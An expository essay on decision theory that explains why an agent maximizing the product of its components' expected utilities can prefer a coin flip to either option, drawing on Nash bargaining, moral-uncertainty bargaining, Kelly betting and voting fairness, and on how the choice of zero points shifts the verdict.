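# When multiplying expected utilities makes an agent prefer a coin flip to either option

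## What does it mean to multiply the expected utilities of an agent's parts?

Decision theory's standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This assumes a single scale of value, but many agents have several. A person can care about both family and work, two members of a couple can have different tastes, and someone who is unsure which moral theory is true still has to act. The product rule is one way to combine these scales into a single ranking of options. It calculates an option's expected utility on each scale separately, then multiplies the results.

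Suppose a person has two values, research and family life, and must accept one of two jobs. Job A has a utility of 1 for research, the most this choice offers, and 0 for family life. Job B has the reverse. Multiplying the two utilities gives 0 for each job. The person cannot take half of each job but can toss a fair coin to choose between them. Before the toss, the expected utility for each value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so the product is ¼. Someone who follows the product rule therefore strictly prefers the toss to either job, although the toss can only end in A or B.

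An agent with one utility function never prefers a fair coin flip between A and B to both options. The flip's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of A and B, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. If A and B are equally good, the agent is indifferent between the flip and either option.

### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure option is a lottery in which the agent takes one option with probability 1. Lotteries can be mixed, and pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise.

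Utilities come from preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can measure Bangkok's utility by offering the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusting the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of ¾, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility ¾. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and the numbers would describe the same preferences. The unit and starting point of a utility scale are therefore arbitrary, and preferences alone give no way to compare one person's unit with another's. Two travellers could agree about every lottery even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes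 it less than the alternatives.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected utility of some single function whenever its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
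- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: for any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above 0, L is at least as good as M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N.

The product rule violates the independence axiom. The idea behind the axiom is that N is equally likely on both sides of the comparison, so it should not affect which side the agent prefers.

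### The formula

A component is any one of the values, drives, moral theories or persons whose utilities go into the single ranking. Each component i has a utility function, and $U_i(L)$ stands for its expected utility for lottery L. Each also has a weight $w_i$, which sets how much influence it has, and a zero point $d_i$, the level from which the rule measures its utility. The weights add up to 1. The score of a lottery is then

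$$\text{Score}(L)=\prod_{i}\bigl(U_i(L)-d_i\bigr)^{w_i}$$

and the agent prefers whichever lottery scores higher. The formula applies only to lotteries that leave no component below its zero point. Without that restriction, two losses could multiply into an apparent gain.

The rule appears in the literature in three forms, which can look like different proposals. Write $x_i$ for $U_i(L)-d_i$, and let $k_i$ be any positive exponents in the same proportions as the weights:

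$$\prod_i x_i^{k_i}\qquad\qquad \Bigl(\prod_i x_i^{k_i}\Bigr)^{1/\sum_i k_i}\qquad\qquad \sum_i w_i\ln x_i$$

The first is a weighted product. The second is a weighted geometric mean, which equals the Score above because dividing each exponent by their total turns it into a weight. The third is a weighted sum of logarithms, with the logarithm of zero counting as minus infinity. All three rank lotteries identically because taking a root or a logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores. *The Geometric Expectation*, a 2022 post by Scott Garrabrant, makes this point and argues for thinking in terms of the geometric mean because it keeps the units of the thing it averages, whereas Garrabrant questions what a "log dollar" would be. In the example of the two jobs, with weights of ½ each, the plain product gives the coin flip ¼, the geometric mean gives it ½, and both give each job 0.

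A utility scale has two arbitrary features, its unit and its starting point, and the way the product rule handles them explains much of its appeal and many of its problems. Changing the unit doesn't affect the rule's ranking. If someone measures research in units a tenth of the size, every research utility becomes ten times larger, and every lottery's score is multiplied by $10^{w_1}$. Job A is now (10, 0) and the coin flip is (5, ½), but A and B still score 0 and the flip still ranks first. The same change can alter the ranking under the weighted-sum rule, which adds up the weighted expected utilities. With equal weights, that rule gave both jobs and the coin flip a score of ½, but after the change of unit it gives A a score of 5 and B a score of ½. Using it therefore requires first deciding how much research is worth how much family life, which the product rule doesn't require.

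Moving a component's zero point on its own can change what the agent prefers. Adding the same constant to the component's utilities and its zero point has no effect, because the formula uses only the difference between them. But if the zero point for research is lowered by one unit and everything else stays the same, A becomes (2, 0), B becomes (1, 1) and the coin flip becomes (1½, ½). Their scores are 0, 1 and about 0.87, so the agent now prefers job B to both job A and the coin flip, even though the jobs and how each value ranks them have not changed. The choice of zero point is therefore a substantive assumption, and the four axioms do not determine where it should lie.

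### Averaging first, multiplying second

The result depends on the order of the two operations as well as on the multiplication. The product rule first averages over chance within each component, then multiplies across components. An agent that instead multiplied the components' utilities for each possible outcome and then averaged the products would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Each outcome would have one fixed number, the agent would maximize the average of that number, and all four axioms would hold. For the two jobs, this reversed procedure gives 0 for each job and therefore 0 for the coin flip between them.

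Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, have an example that separates the two procedures neatly. Someone gives equal credence to two moral theories and faces two equally likely states of the world. Act *a* has utilities (2, 1) in one state and (1, 2) in the other. Act *b* has utilities (2, 1) in both. With the zero points at 0:

| | Act *a* | Act *b* |
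|---|---|---|
| Expected utilities of the two theories | (1½, 1½) | (2, 1) |
| Average first, then take the geometric mean | 1.5 | about 1.41 |
| Take the geometric mean first, then average | about 1.41 | about 1.41 |
| Weighted sum | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the first procedure scores the two acts differently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the scores as roughly 0.58 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the base-2 logarithms of 1.5 and 1.41. They describe the resulting attitude as aversion to moral risk. In every state, act *b* is good according to one theory and mediocre according to the other, while act *a* has the same middling expectation on both. The rule penalises spread between theories but not spread between states within a theory, because it averages over states before it multiplies.

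In logarithmic form, the agent maximizes a weighted sum in which each term is the logarithm of a part's average utility over outcomes. This sum is easy to mistake for an expected utility because the weights look like probabilities. If each term were instead the average of a logarithm, the agent would be maximizing the expected value of an ordinary utility function, and it would not strictly prefer the coin flip to both options.

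### From two bargainers to one agent

The product originally applied to bargaining between two people, not to the parts of a single agent. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should each expect to get when they can gain by cooperating in more than one way and neither can affect the other without the other's consent. He set both utilities to zero at the outcome of no cooperation, which left the unit of each scale arbitrary. He imposed three conditions on the bargain: no other available bargain is better for both people; if the situation is symmetrical, they get equal utilities; and if a bargain is the fair one in a large set of possibilities, it is still the fair one when the set is narrowed to a smaller one that contains it. The only bargain that meets all three conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two utilities.

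We can prove this by choosing units so that the point with the greatest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a point into (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the two parties and has one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2. The first two conditions allow only (1, 1) as the solution for that square. By the third condition, it is also the solution for the original, smaller set.

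Nash's proof requires the set of possible utility pairs to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two available pairs is also available. He ensures this by letting the parties randomize between agreements. He remarks that in situations where only one of the two can benefit in the end, the fair bargain might be an agreement to "use a probability method to decide who is to gain." The choice between the two jobs has the same structure, except that the parties are an agent's values rather than people.

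Most bargains can be settled without a coin flip. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and the solution is for Bill to trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but maximizing the product gives it to Jack because he gains less from the rest of the trade. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which is a larger total but a product of only 56.

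Nash's two bargainers each maximize their own expected utility. The product of those utilities is used to find the deal they would strike, but neither of them is trying to maximize it. Turning the product into a principle for a single agent took further steps.

One of them is Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Its components are moral theories, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. Nash's original formula has no weights, so they use the asymmetric version from later bargaining theory, in which the weights are exponents. Because $x^a x^b = x^{a+b}$, listing one theory with a credence of 0.6 gives the same result as listing two identical copies of it with 0.3 each. By contrast, if an agent follows whichever theory has the highest credence, splitting a theory in two can change the verdict. The main rival to bargaining in this field,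 "maximise expected choiceworthiness", applies the weighted-sum rule to moral theories. It needs a common unit across theories, which many philosophers doubt exists. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that at least one version of the rival was better. The version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls the matter an open question. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a different bargaining-based approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*.

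The draft treats the product as a way to choose from a menu of options. Strictly speaking, this gives the agent no preferences between lotteries, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to adapt the independence axiom before they can say that the product violates it. Garrabrant goes further and uses the product to rank lotteries. In *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of online posts, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title phrase loosely for techniques that tend to maximize the geometric mean of some natural quantity. These include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, which is sizing bets to maximize the expected logarithm of one's wealth.

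For a post of 27 November 2022 on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Garrabrant adopted something more exact, while warning that it was good enough only for that post. A preference ordering over lotteries is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval, such that L is at least as good as M exactly when

$$\prod_{U} U(L)^{P(U)}\;\ge\;\prod_{U} U(M)^{P(U)}$$

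where $U(L)$ is the expected utility of L according to U. This is the product rule again, with the utility functions as components and their probabilities as weights. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, its lower end serves as the zero point. An expected-utility maximizer with a utility function of this kind satisfies the definition trivially, by putting probability 1 on that function. The converse fails, since the person with the two jobs is geometrically rational and has preferences that no single utility function can represent. Garrabrant accepts that consequence and gives up the independence axiom.

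## Why can a coin flip score higher than both options, and when does it?

In the choice between the two jobs, even a biased coin scores higher than either job, as long as it can land on both sides. If the person takes job A with probability p and job B otherwise, the expected utility is p for research and 1 − p for family life. With equal weights, the plain product is p(1 − p). It is 0 at p = 0 and at p = 1, where one value is certain to have a utility of 0, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = ½, so a fair coin scores highest. A coin that lands on job A 99 times in 100 still scores 0.0099, which is more than either job.

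A coin flip can also score higher than both options when each option gives every component some utility. Suppose job A is worth 1 for research and 0.5 for family life, and job B is worth 0.5 for research and 1 for family life. Each job scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A fair coin flip between them gives research and family life an expected utility of 0.75 each, so the flip scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, uses a general version of this example, with options worth (1, c) and (c, 1) for any c between 0 and 1. Each option scores c, and the coin flip scores ((1 + c)/2)². The coin flip's advantage is ((1 − c)/2)², which is 0.0625 at c = 0.5 and 0.0025 at c = 0.9. It shrinks quickly as the options become more alike but disappears only when they are identical. Peitler counts this advantage against Nash's bargaining solution because it violates an axiom that Peitler calls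 "no benefit of randomization", which requires any option that is among the best without lotteries to remain among the best when lotteries are available. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed the best-known alternative to Nash's solution in 1975. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could get, and it fails the axiom in the same example.

### Where the extra score comes from

For two components with equal weights, a line of algebra shows what the coin contributes. Let one option have utilities $(x_1, x_2)$ and the other $(y_1, y_2)$, all measured from the zero points. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, the product of the expected utilities is

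$$p\,x_1x_2+(1-p)\,y_1y_2-p(1-p)(x_1-y_1)(x_2-y_2)$$

The first two terms are the average of the options' own products, which is the score from multiplying before averaging. The last term is the correction for averaging first. If the components rank the two options in opposite orders, one of the differences is positive and the other is negative, so subtracting their product raises the score. If the components rank the options in the same order, subtracting it lowers the score.

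The quantity $p(1-p)(x_1-y_1)(x_2-y_2)$ is the covariance of the two utilities. It is negative when one option has the higher first utility and the other has the higher second utility. In the original choice between the two jobs, the options' own products are 0 and the covariance for a fair coin is −¼, so the coin flip's entire score of ¼ comes from the conflict between the two values.

The product rule uses only the averages, which are balanced for the coin flip even though neither result is. A third job certain to be worth ½ to research and ½ to family life would tie with the coin flip.

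A coin flip can score lower than the better option even when the components disagree about which option that is. For example, if one option is worth (1, 0.8) and another is worth (0.5, 1), their products are 0.8 and 0.5. A fair coin flip gives (0.75, 0.9), with a product of 0.675. That is slightly above the average of the two products, 0.65, as the formula implies, but well below 0.8. Changing the odds doesn't help. If p is the chance of the first option, the product is 0.5 + 0.4p − 0.1p², which keeps rising all the way to p = 1, so the agent takes the first option for certain.

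### Why a mixture is never worse than the worse option

The covariance formula covers only two components with equal weights, but a more general argument allows any number of components and any positive weights $w_i$. In this argument, $x$ and $y$ are the lists of the components' expected utilities under two lotteries, and $G(x)=\prod_i x_i^{w_i}$ is the weighted geometric mean of $x$.

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so a mixture that leads to the first lottery with probability p gives component i exactly $z_i = p\,x_i+(1-p)\,y_i$. The weighted geometric mean is concave, which means that

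$$G(z)\;\ge\;p\,G(x)+(1-p)\,G(y)$$

The proof of concavity needs only the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means: a weighted geometric mean of some numbers is never larger than their weighted arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Suppose every $z_i$ is positive. Applying the inequality twice gives

$$\frac{p\,G(x)}{G(z)}=\prod_i\Bigl(\frac{p\,x_i}{z_i}\Bigr)^{w_i}\le\sum_i w_i\frac{p\,x_i}{z_i},\qquad \frac{(1-p)\,G(y)}{G(z)}\le\sum_i w_i\frac{(1-p)\,y_i}{z_i}$$

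The two sums on the right add up to $\sum_i w_i z_i/z_i$, which is the sum of the weights, 1. So $p\,G(x)+(1-p)\,G(y)$ is at most $G(z)$. If some $z_i$ is 0, that component is 0 under both lotteries, so all three scores are 0 and the inequality still holds.

A mixture therefore scores at least as high as the average of the two options' scores, and so at least as high as the lower one, which means the ranking is quasi-concave.

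Quasi-concavity is a property of the ranking, so it holds for all three forms of the rule. Concavity depends on the formula used, and the plain product isn't concave. For example, an even mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives (½, ½), whose plain product is ¼, while the average of the two options' products is ½. The geometric mean of (½, ½) is ½, which equals the average of the two options' geometric means. The mixture ranks above (0, 0) and below (1, 1) under both formulas, so its low plain product reflects the scale of the scores and doesn't mean that the agent dislikes the mixture.

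An expected-utility maximizer's ranking is also quasi-concave, since it places every mixture between the two options or level with them. The product rule treats ties differently, since a mixture of two tied options can score higher than both. The inequality used in the proof is strict unless $x_i/z_i$ is the same for every component, which requires one option's utilities to be a fixed multiple of the other's. Two options with the same positive score meet that condition only if their utilities are identical. If both options score 0 but no component is at zero under both, any mixture raises every component above zero and so scores more than 0.

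So when two options tie, every mixture of them is strictly better than both, with two exceptions. If each component has the same expected utility under both options, the mixture ties with them. If some component is at zero under both options, it stays at zero whatever the odds, and so does the product. For example, suppose the person with the two jobs also values health, and both jobs leave health at its zero point. The options become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and every mixture scores 0. Apart from these exceptions, the agent is indifferent between the two options but prefers a mixture to either, which alone violates the independence axiom.

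### A test for sure options

When one option scores higher than another, the proof leaves open whether some mixture beats both. There is an exact test. Let x be a sure option that leaves every component above its zero point. Then x is at least as good as every lottery over the available options if and only if, for each alternative y,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{y_i}{x_i}\;\le\;1$$

Each ratio is what a component would get from y divided by what it gets from x. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives the weighted average of the proportional changes from switching to y. Option x therefore passes the test if no alternative would give a positive weighted average percentage gain.

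To see why an option that fails the test can't be the best choice, suppose the sum is above 1 for some y, and replace x by a lottery with a small chance ε of y. In logarithmic form, the score of this lottery is

$$\sum_i w_i\ln\bigl(x_i+\varepsilon(y_i-x_i)\bigr)$$

At ε = 0, this changes at the rate $\sum_i w_i(y_i-x_i)/x_i$, which is the sum in the test minus 1. The rate is positive, so the agent is better off with a small enough chance of y than with x alone.

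In the other direction, suppose x passes against every alternative. For a lottery with expected utilities z, the inequality between the two kinds of mean gives

$$\frac{G(z)}{G(x)}=\prod_i\Bigl(\frac{z_i}{x_i}\Bigr)^{w_i}\le\sum_i w_i\,\frac{z_i}{x_i}$$

The sum on the right is linear in z, so a lottery's sum is the average of its options' sums, weighted by their probabilities. None of the options' sums exceeds 1, so no lottery scores higher than x. A lottery with different expected utilities can't tie with x either, because a mixture of the two would then score higher than both.

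The same argument works when x is itself a lottery, so the test can also confirm that a particular coin is the best one available. Some mixture of x and y beats both exactly when each fails the test against the other. This is because the logarithm of the score is a concave curve along the line from x to y. If both options fail, the curve rises as it leaves either end, so its peak lies in between. If one passes, the peak is at that end. An option that leaves a component at zero always fails against any alternative that makes that component positive, because the ratio is infinite.

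With equal weights, the two pairs of options discussed above come out as follows:

| Switch from | to | Component 1 | Component 2 | Weighted average of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) | −50% | +25% | 0.875 |
| (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.8) | +100% | −20% | 1.4 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | −50% | +100% | 1.25 |
| (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | +100% | −50% | 1.25 |

The option worth (1, 0.8) passes, so it beats every coin. In the other pair, both options fail, so some coin beats them both.

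Switching from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) and switching back can both count as gains because percentage changes depend on the starting point. Going from 1 to 0.5 is a loss of 50%, whereas going from 0.5 to 1 is a gain of 100%. Under the weighted-sum rule, one unit of a component's utility always counts for the same amount, so for any pair of options, a gain in one direction is an equal loss in the other. Under the product rule, a small increase in component i's utility counts in proportion to $w_i/x_i$, so an extra unit matters more when the component has less. This makes a coin flip attractive. It also makes the result depend on where each component's zero point is, since the percentages are measured from there.

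If a lottery with expected utilities x passes the test, it also maximizes the weighted sum of expected utilities with weights $w_i/x_i$. The product rule still differs from ordinary expected-utility maximization. When the winner is a genuine mixture, the product rule ranks it strictly above each of the options in it, while the weighted sum ranks them all equally. The weights also depend on the winner, so they can change whenever the available options change.

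### The same test in voting and investment

Researchers who study voting use the same condition as a measure of fairness. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, consider voting rules whose result is a lottery over alternatives, or equivalently a division of a budget between them. To measure how fair a lottery x is to n voters, they find the alternative y that makes the average ratio

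$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(x)}$$

as large as possible. They call this number the lottery's proportional fairness, a measure that began in work on communication networks. A lower number is better, and it can't go below 1, since comparing x with itself gives exactly 1. The lottery that maximizes the product of the voters' utilities reaches 1. This is the test above with voters as the components and equal weights. A related inequality appears in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), as part of a proof that under the product rule no voter can more than double their utility by misreporting their preferences.

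The test also guarantees each component a minimum. No term in the sum is negative, so if the sum is at most 1, each term is at most 1, and $x_i \ge w_i\,y_i$ for every alternative y. Under the best lottery, each component therefore has an expected utility of at least its weight times its maximum among the available options. A component with a weight of 0.3 gets at least 30% of its maximum, however many other components conflict with it. The guarantee applies only to expected utility. In the choice between the two jobs, the research component reaches its guaranteed half through a 50% chance of its maximum utility.

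In finance, the condition describes a log-optimal portfolio, the division of money among assets that maximizes expected log wealth, as in Kelly betting. Market states correspond to components, their probabilities to weights, and the share of money in each asset to an option's probability. In *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization*, Ramdas (2026) states that a strategy in any convex family is log-optimal if and only if the expected ratio of any rival's wealth to its own is at most 1, and credits the result to Bell and Cover (1988). *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) gives a short argument that the ratio condition implies log-optimality. The expected logarithm of the ratio is at most the logarithm of the expected ratio, which is at most 0, so no rival has higher expected log wealth.

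Ramdas adds a new third equivalent condition, which also applies to components. Suppose we pick one component at random, with probability equal to its weight, and multiply its expected utility under x by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If x is the best lottery, then for any given rival, the result exceeds that component's expected utility under the rival at least half the time. In the choice between the two jobs, we can compare the fair coin flip with job A. If the component is research, the coin flip loses, since ½ times a number below 2 is less than 1. If the component is family life, the coin flip wins, since job A gives family life nothing, so the coin flip wins exactly half the time overall.

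Randomizing between jobs is thus mathematically the same as diversifying between assets, which explains why spreading things out can raise the score. But the parallel doesn't show that spreading out probability is as sensible as spreading out money. An investor who divides money between two assets owns some of each in every state of the market, whereas the person who tosses a coin ends up with only one job, which does nothing for the other value. The investor is also an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so never ranks a coin flip between two portfolios strictly above both.

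### How the odds depend on the weights

Unequal weights change the best odds for the coin flip. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 covers the simplest case, in which two moral theories rank two options in opposite orders and each theory's zero point is the utility of the option it ranks lower. The agent should then choose each theory's higher-ranked option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Someone with 70% credence in the first theory should take the option it ranks higher with a probability of 70%. They call this the random dictator point, because picking one theory at random, according to the credences, and following it would give the same lottery.

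The ratio test gives a quick proof. Choose units so that the options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), let w be the weight of the first component, and let p be the chance of the first option. The lottery is then worth (p, 1 − p). It passes the test against the first option only if w/p ≤ 1, and against the second only if (1 − w)/(1 − p) ≤ 1. The first condition requires p ≥ w and the second requires p ≤ w, so p = w.

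Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the score rises steadily as the odds approach this point from either side. For example, with a weight of 0.7, a 60% chance of the first option is better than a 50% chance. An agent that can't arrange the ideal odds should therefore get as close as it can from whichever side it is on. The strength of each component's preference doesn't affect the ideal odds, because the rule doesn't depend on the units of utility.

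When the zero points lie elsewhere, the chances no longer have to equal the weights, and the best choice may be one option for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 3 covers these cases geometrically. The two options are points on a graph with one component's utility on each axis, and the straight line through them is extended until it meets both axes. A different component's utility is zero at each end of this line, so Proposition 1 gives the best point on it. If that point lies between the two options, the agent chooses the corresponding lottery. If it lies beyond one of them, the agent takes that option for certain.

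For the options worth (1, 0.8) and (0.5, 1), the extended line runs from (3, 0) to (0, 1.2). With equal weights, the best point on it is halfway along, at (1.5, 0.6). That is beyond (1, 0.8), so the agent takes the first option without a coin flip, in agreement with the ratio test. If the first component's weight is ¼, the best point moves to (0.75, 0.9), halfway between the two options. A fair coin flip is then the best choice, even though the weights are unequal.

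This agent uses a coin only when the first component's weight, w, is between 1/6 and 1/3. It always takes the second option below that range and the first option above it. Within the range, the chance of the first option is 6w − 1, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the weight increases by only 1/6. For options worth (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the range is 1/3 to 2/3, and a weight of 0.6 gives an 80% chance of the first option.

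For options worth (1, c) and (c, 1), the corresponding range of weights is from c/(1 + c) to 1/(1 + c). When c is 0, this includes every possible weight, but when c is 0.9, it is only about 0.47 to 0.53. An agent that follows the product rule will therefore toss a coin at almost any weights when its components conflict sharply, but only at nearly balanced weights when the two options are worth almost the same to each component.

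The agent can also prefer a coin flip when each option alone would push some component below its zero point. For example, options worth (3, −1) and (−1, 3) are both inadmissible. A fair coin flip between them has an expected value of (1, 1), so it is admissible, even though one component will end up below its zero point whichever way the coin lands.

### When a compromise is available

Many conflicts have a third option that suits everyone reasonably well. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Example 4, option A is worth (1, 0), option C is worth (0, 1), and option B is worth (0.7, 0.7), and the zero points are at 0. They report that B beats every other option and every lottery when the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

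The ratio test gives the same range. If w is the first theory's weight, B passes against A when w/0.7 ≤ 1 and against C when (1 − w)/0.7 ≤ 1, so w must be at least 0.3 and at most 0.7. The minimum guarantee also rules out B outside this range, because the best choice must give each theory at least a fraction of its maximum equal to that theory's weight, and B gives each theory only 0.7.

By the same calculation, a compromise worth (m, m) wins whenever neither weight exceeds m. At m = 0.6, the range narrows to weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Below m = 0.5, the compromise never wins, because a fair coin flip between A and C gives each component an expected utility of 0.5, more than the compromise gives either. With equal weights, the product rule therefore favours the coin flip over the compromise only if the compromise is worth less than half of each component's maximum.

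The weighted-sum rule, if it used the same units, would also choose B when w is between 0.3 and 0.7, because A scores w, C scores 1 − w and B scores 0.7. The two rules agree there because B gives both theories the same utility, so equal percentage changes are also equal changes in utility. Outside that range, they choose differently. When w exceeds 0.7, an agent that follows the weighted-sum rule switches from the compromise to taking A for certain, which an agent that follows the product rule never does while the second theory has any weight, because A scores 0 under that rule.

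Instead, it mixes A with B. With w = 0.8, the best lottery gives A a chance of 1/3 and B a chance of 2/3. The expected utilities are 0.8 and about 0.47, and their weighted geometric mean is about 0.72, compared with 0.70 for B alone. The ratio test confirms that no lottery does better, since the sum is exactly 1 for both A and B and about 0.43 for C. As w rises from 0.7 towards 1, the chance of A rises steadily from 0 towards 1, and the first theory's expected utility equals its weight.

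Every option in the lottery, here A and B, has a sum of exactly 1. The sum for the lottery as a whole is 1, because it compares the lottery with itself, and it is also the average of the options' sums. If none of those sums can exceed 1 and their average is 1, each must equal 1. Options with a sum below 1 get no probability.

When there are many options, this pattern can be used to calculate the best lottery. *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) describes an algorithm that Thomas Cover developed for log-optimal portfolios, which also works here without changes. It starts with a lottery that gives every option some chance, then repeatedly multiplies each option's probability by its sum against the current lottery. The new probabilities always add up to 1, and the score rises towards its maximum. In the example with w = 0.8, one step from equal chances changes the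 probabilities of A, B and C to about 47%, 41% and 12%. Further steps shrink C's probability towards 0 and bring A and B towards 1/3 and 2/3. For the original two jobs, with a weight of 0.6 on research, one step from a fair coin reaches the best lottery. The sums are 1.2 for job A and 0.8 for job B, so the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the weights.

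## How far does the verdict depend on how the choice is described?

To calculate the best odds, an agent needs its options and weights, but it must also set each component's zero point, decide which choices to consider together, and decide what counts as one component. Each of these three decisions can determine whether a coin flip ranks highest.

### Where should the zero point lie?

When people bargain, the zero point is often what each side has if they fail to agree. If a buyer and a seller can't settle on a price, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the goods, and both can measure their gains from there. Values and moral theories have no such fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so it isn't obvious what would happen if they failed to agree. They suggest choosing whichever zero point leads to good advice, and list three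 candidates: the worst available outcome for each theory, the expected result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and an outside standard such as doing nothing. They find none of the three uniquely compelling.

The worst available outcome is the easiest to work with, and it was the zero point in the choice between the two jobs. Its weakness is that an option nobody would take can change the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether all sentient animals count morally or only humans. He has four applications, which the two versions of utilitarianism value as follows:

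| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence. Without the migraine research, the zero points are the worst remaining outcomes, 10 for all-species utilitarianism and 0 for humans-only utilitarianism. Eradicating the disease then scores 5 × 9 = 45, cash transfers and leaflets both score 0, and no lottery beats 45. Including the migraine research lowers the zero point for all-species utilitarianism to −50. Cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project scores 65 × 9 = 585, so Abdullah should fund the cash transfers, even though the only change is the addition of an application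 he would never accept. Measured from the lower zero point, the disease project's 5-unit advantage over cash transfers under all-species utilitarianism is a gain of only about 8%, which doesn't make up for its 10% loss under humans-only utilitarianism.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the worst outcome only from options for which no alternative is better on one theory and at least as good on the other. That excludes the migraine research. But it would not exclude a project worth −50 on all-species utilitarianism and 10.1 on humans-only utilitarianism, because that project would be the best available on the humans-only theory. Adding it would change Abdullah's choice in the same way.

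Their second candidate is the random dictator point. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, considers a counterpart in bargaining between people, where two parties know that if they can't agree, one of them, chosen with equal probability, will pick the bargain. For the two jobs with equal weights, this puts the zero point at (½, ½). A fair coin flip is then the only lottery that leaves neither value below its zero point, so the rule recommends it, but only because the zero point was set at the coin flip's own expected utilities.

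The random dictator point can also produce a lottery when zero points at the worst outcomes wouldn't. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the first component has a weight of 0.6. With zero points at the worst outcomes, the agent chooses the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), for certain. The random dictator point is (0.6, 0.4), so the compromise is only 0.1 above the zero point for the first component and 0.3 above it for the second. The best choice is then a lottery with about a 12% chance of (1, 0) and an 88% chance of the compromise. The first component's larger weight favors it both by increasing its exponent and by raising its zero point.

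Doing nothing seems a more natural zero point, but it makes the answer depend on the present situation. Suppose the current life of the person with the two job offers is worth 0.6 for research and 0.2 for family. A fair coin flip would give research 0.5, which is below its zero point. If p is the chance of the research job, the score is (p − 0.6)(0.8 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. Research gets better odds because it is already doing better, even though the two values have equal weights. Some choices also have no neutral way of doing nothing. If someone can either kill one person or let two others die, doing nothing means letting the two die, which is one of the options in dispute.

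Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, describes the zero point for a group of people as an achievable "default world", so everyone can be at zero or above at the same time. Garrabrant suggests that understanding boundaries might help define it. This seems more promising for separate people than for one person's values, which share a body, a salary and a calendar.

The zero point can also be an average, and this can guarantee that some lottery beats every sure option. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) studies how to assign objects to people and measures each person's gain from their average utility over the objects. In one example, three people each get one of three products, and all three rank the products in the same order. The worst product is below average for everyone, so whoever gets it falls below zero. Aldridge checked all six assignments and found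 that none scores above 0. But a lottery can put all three people above zero. The second person hardly cares whether they get the best or the middle product, so the first person can have most of the chance of the best product if the second gets a slightly smaller chance of the worst.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, avoids fixing a zero point in advance by picking the outcome and the reference point together, making the product of the differences between them as large as possible. This doesn't help with the two jobs. Any lottery over them that is better than another for research is worse for family life, so no pair of lotteries gives a positive product. The direction of measurement also matters. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, finds that Nash's conditions lead to different results depending on whether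 people describe a negotiation as gains over no agreement or as sacrifices from an ideal.

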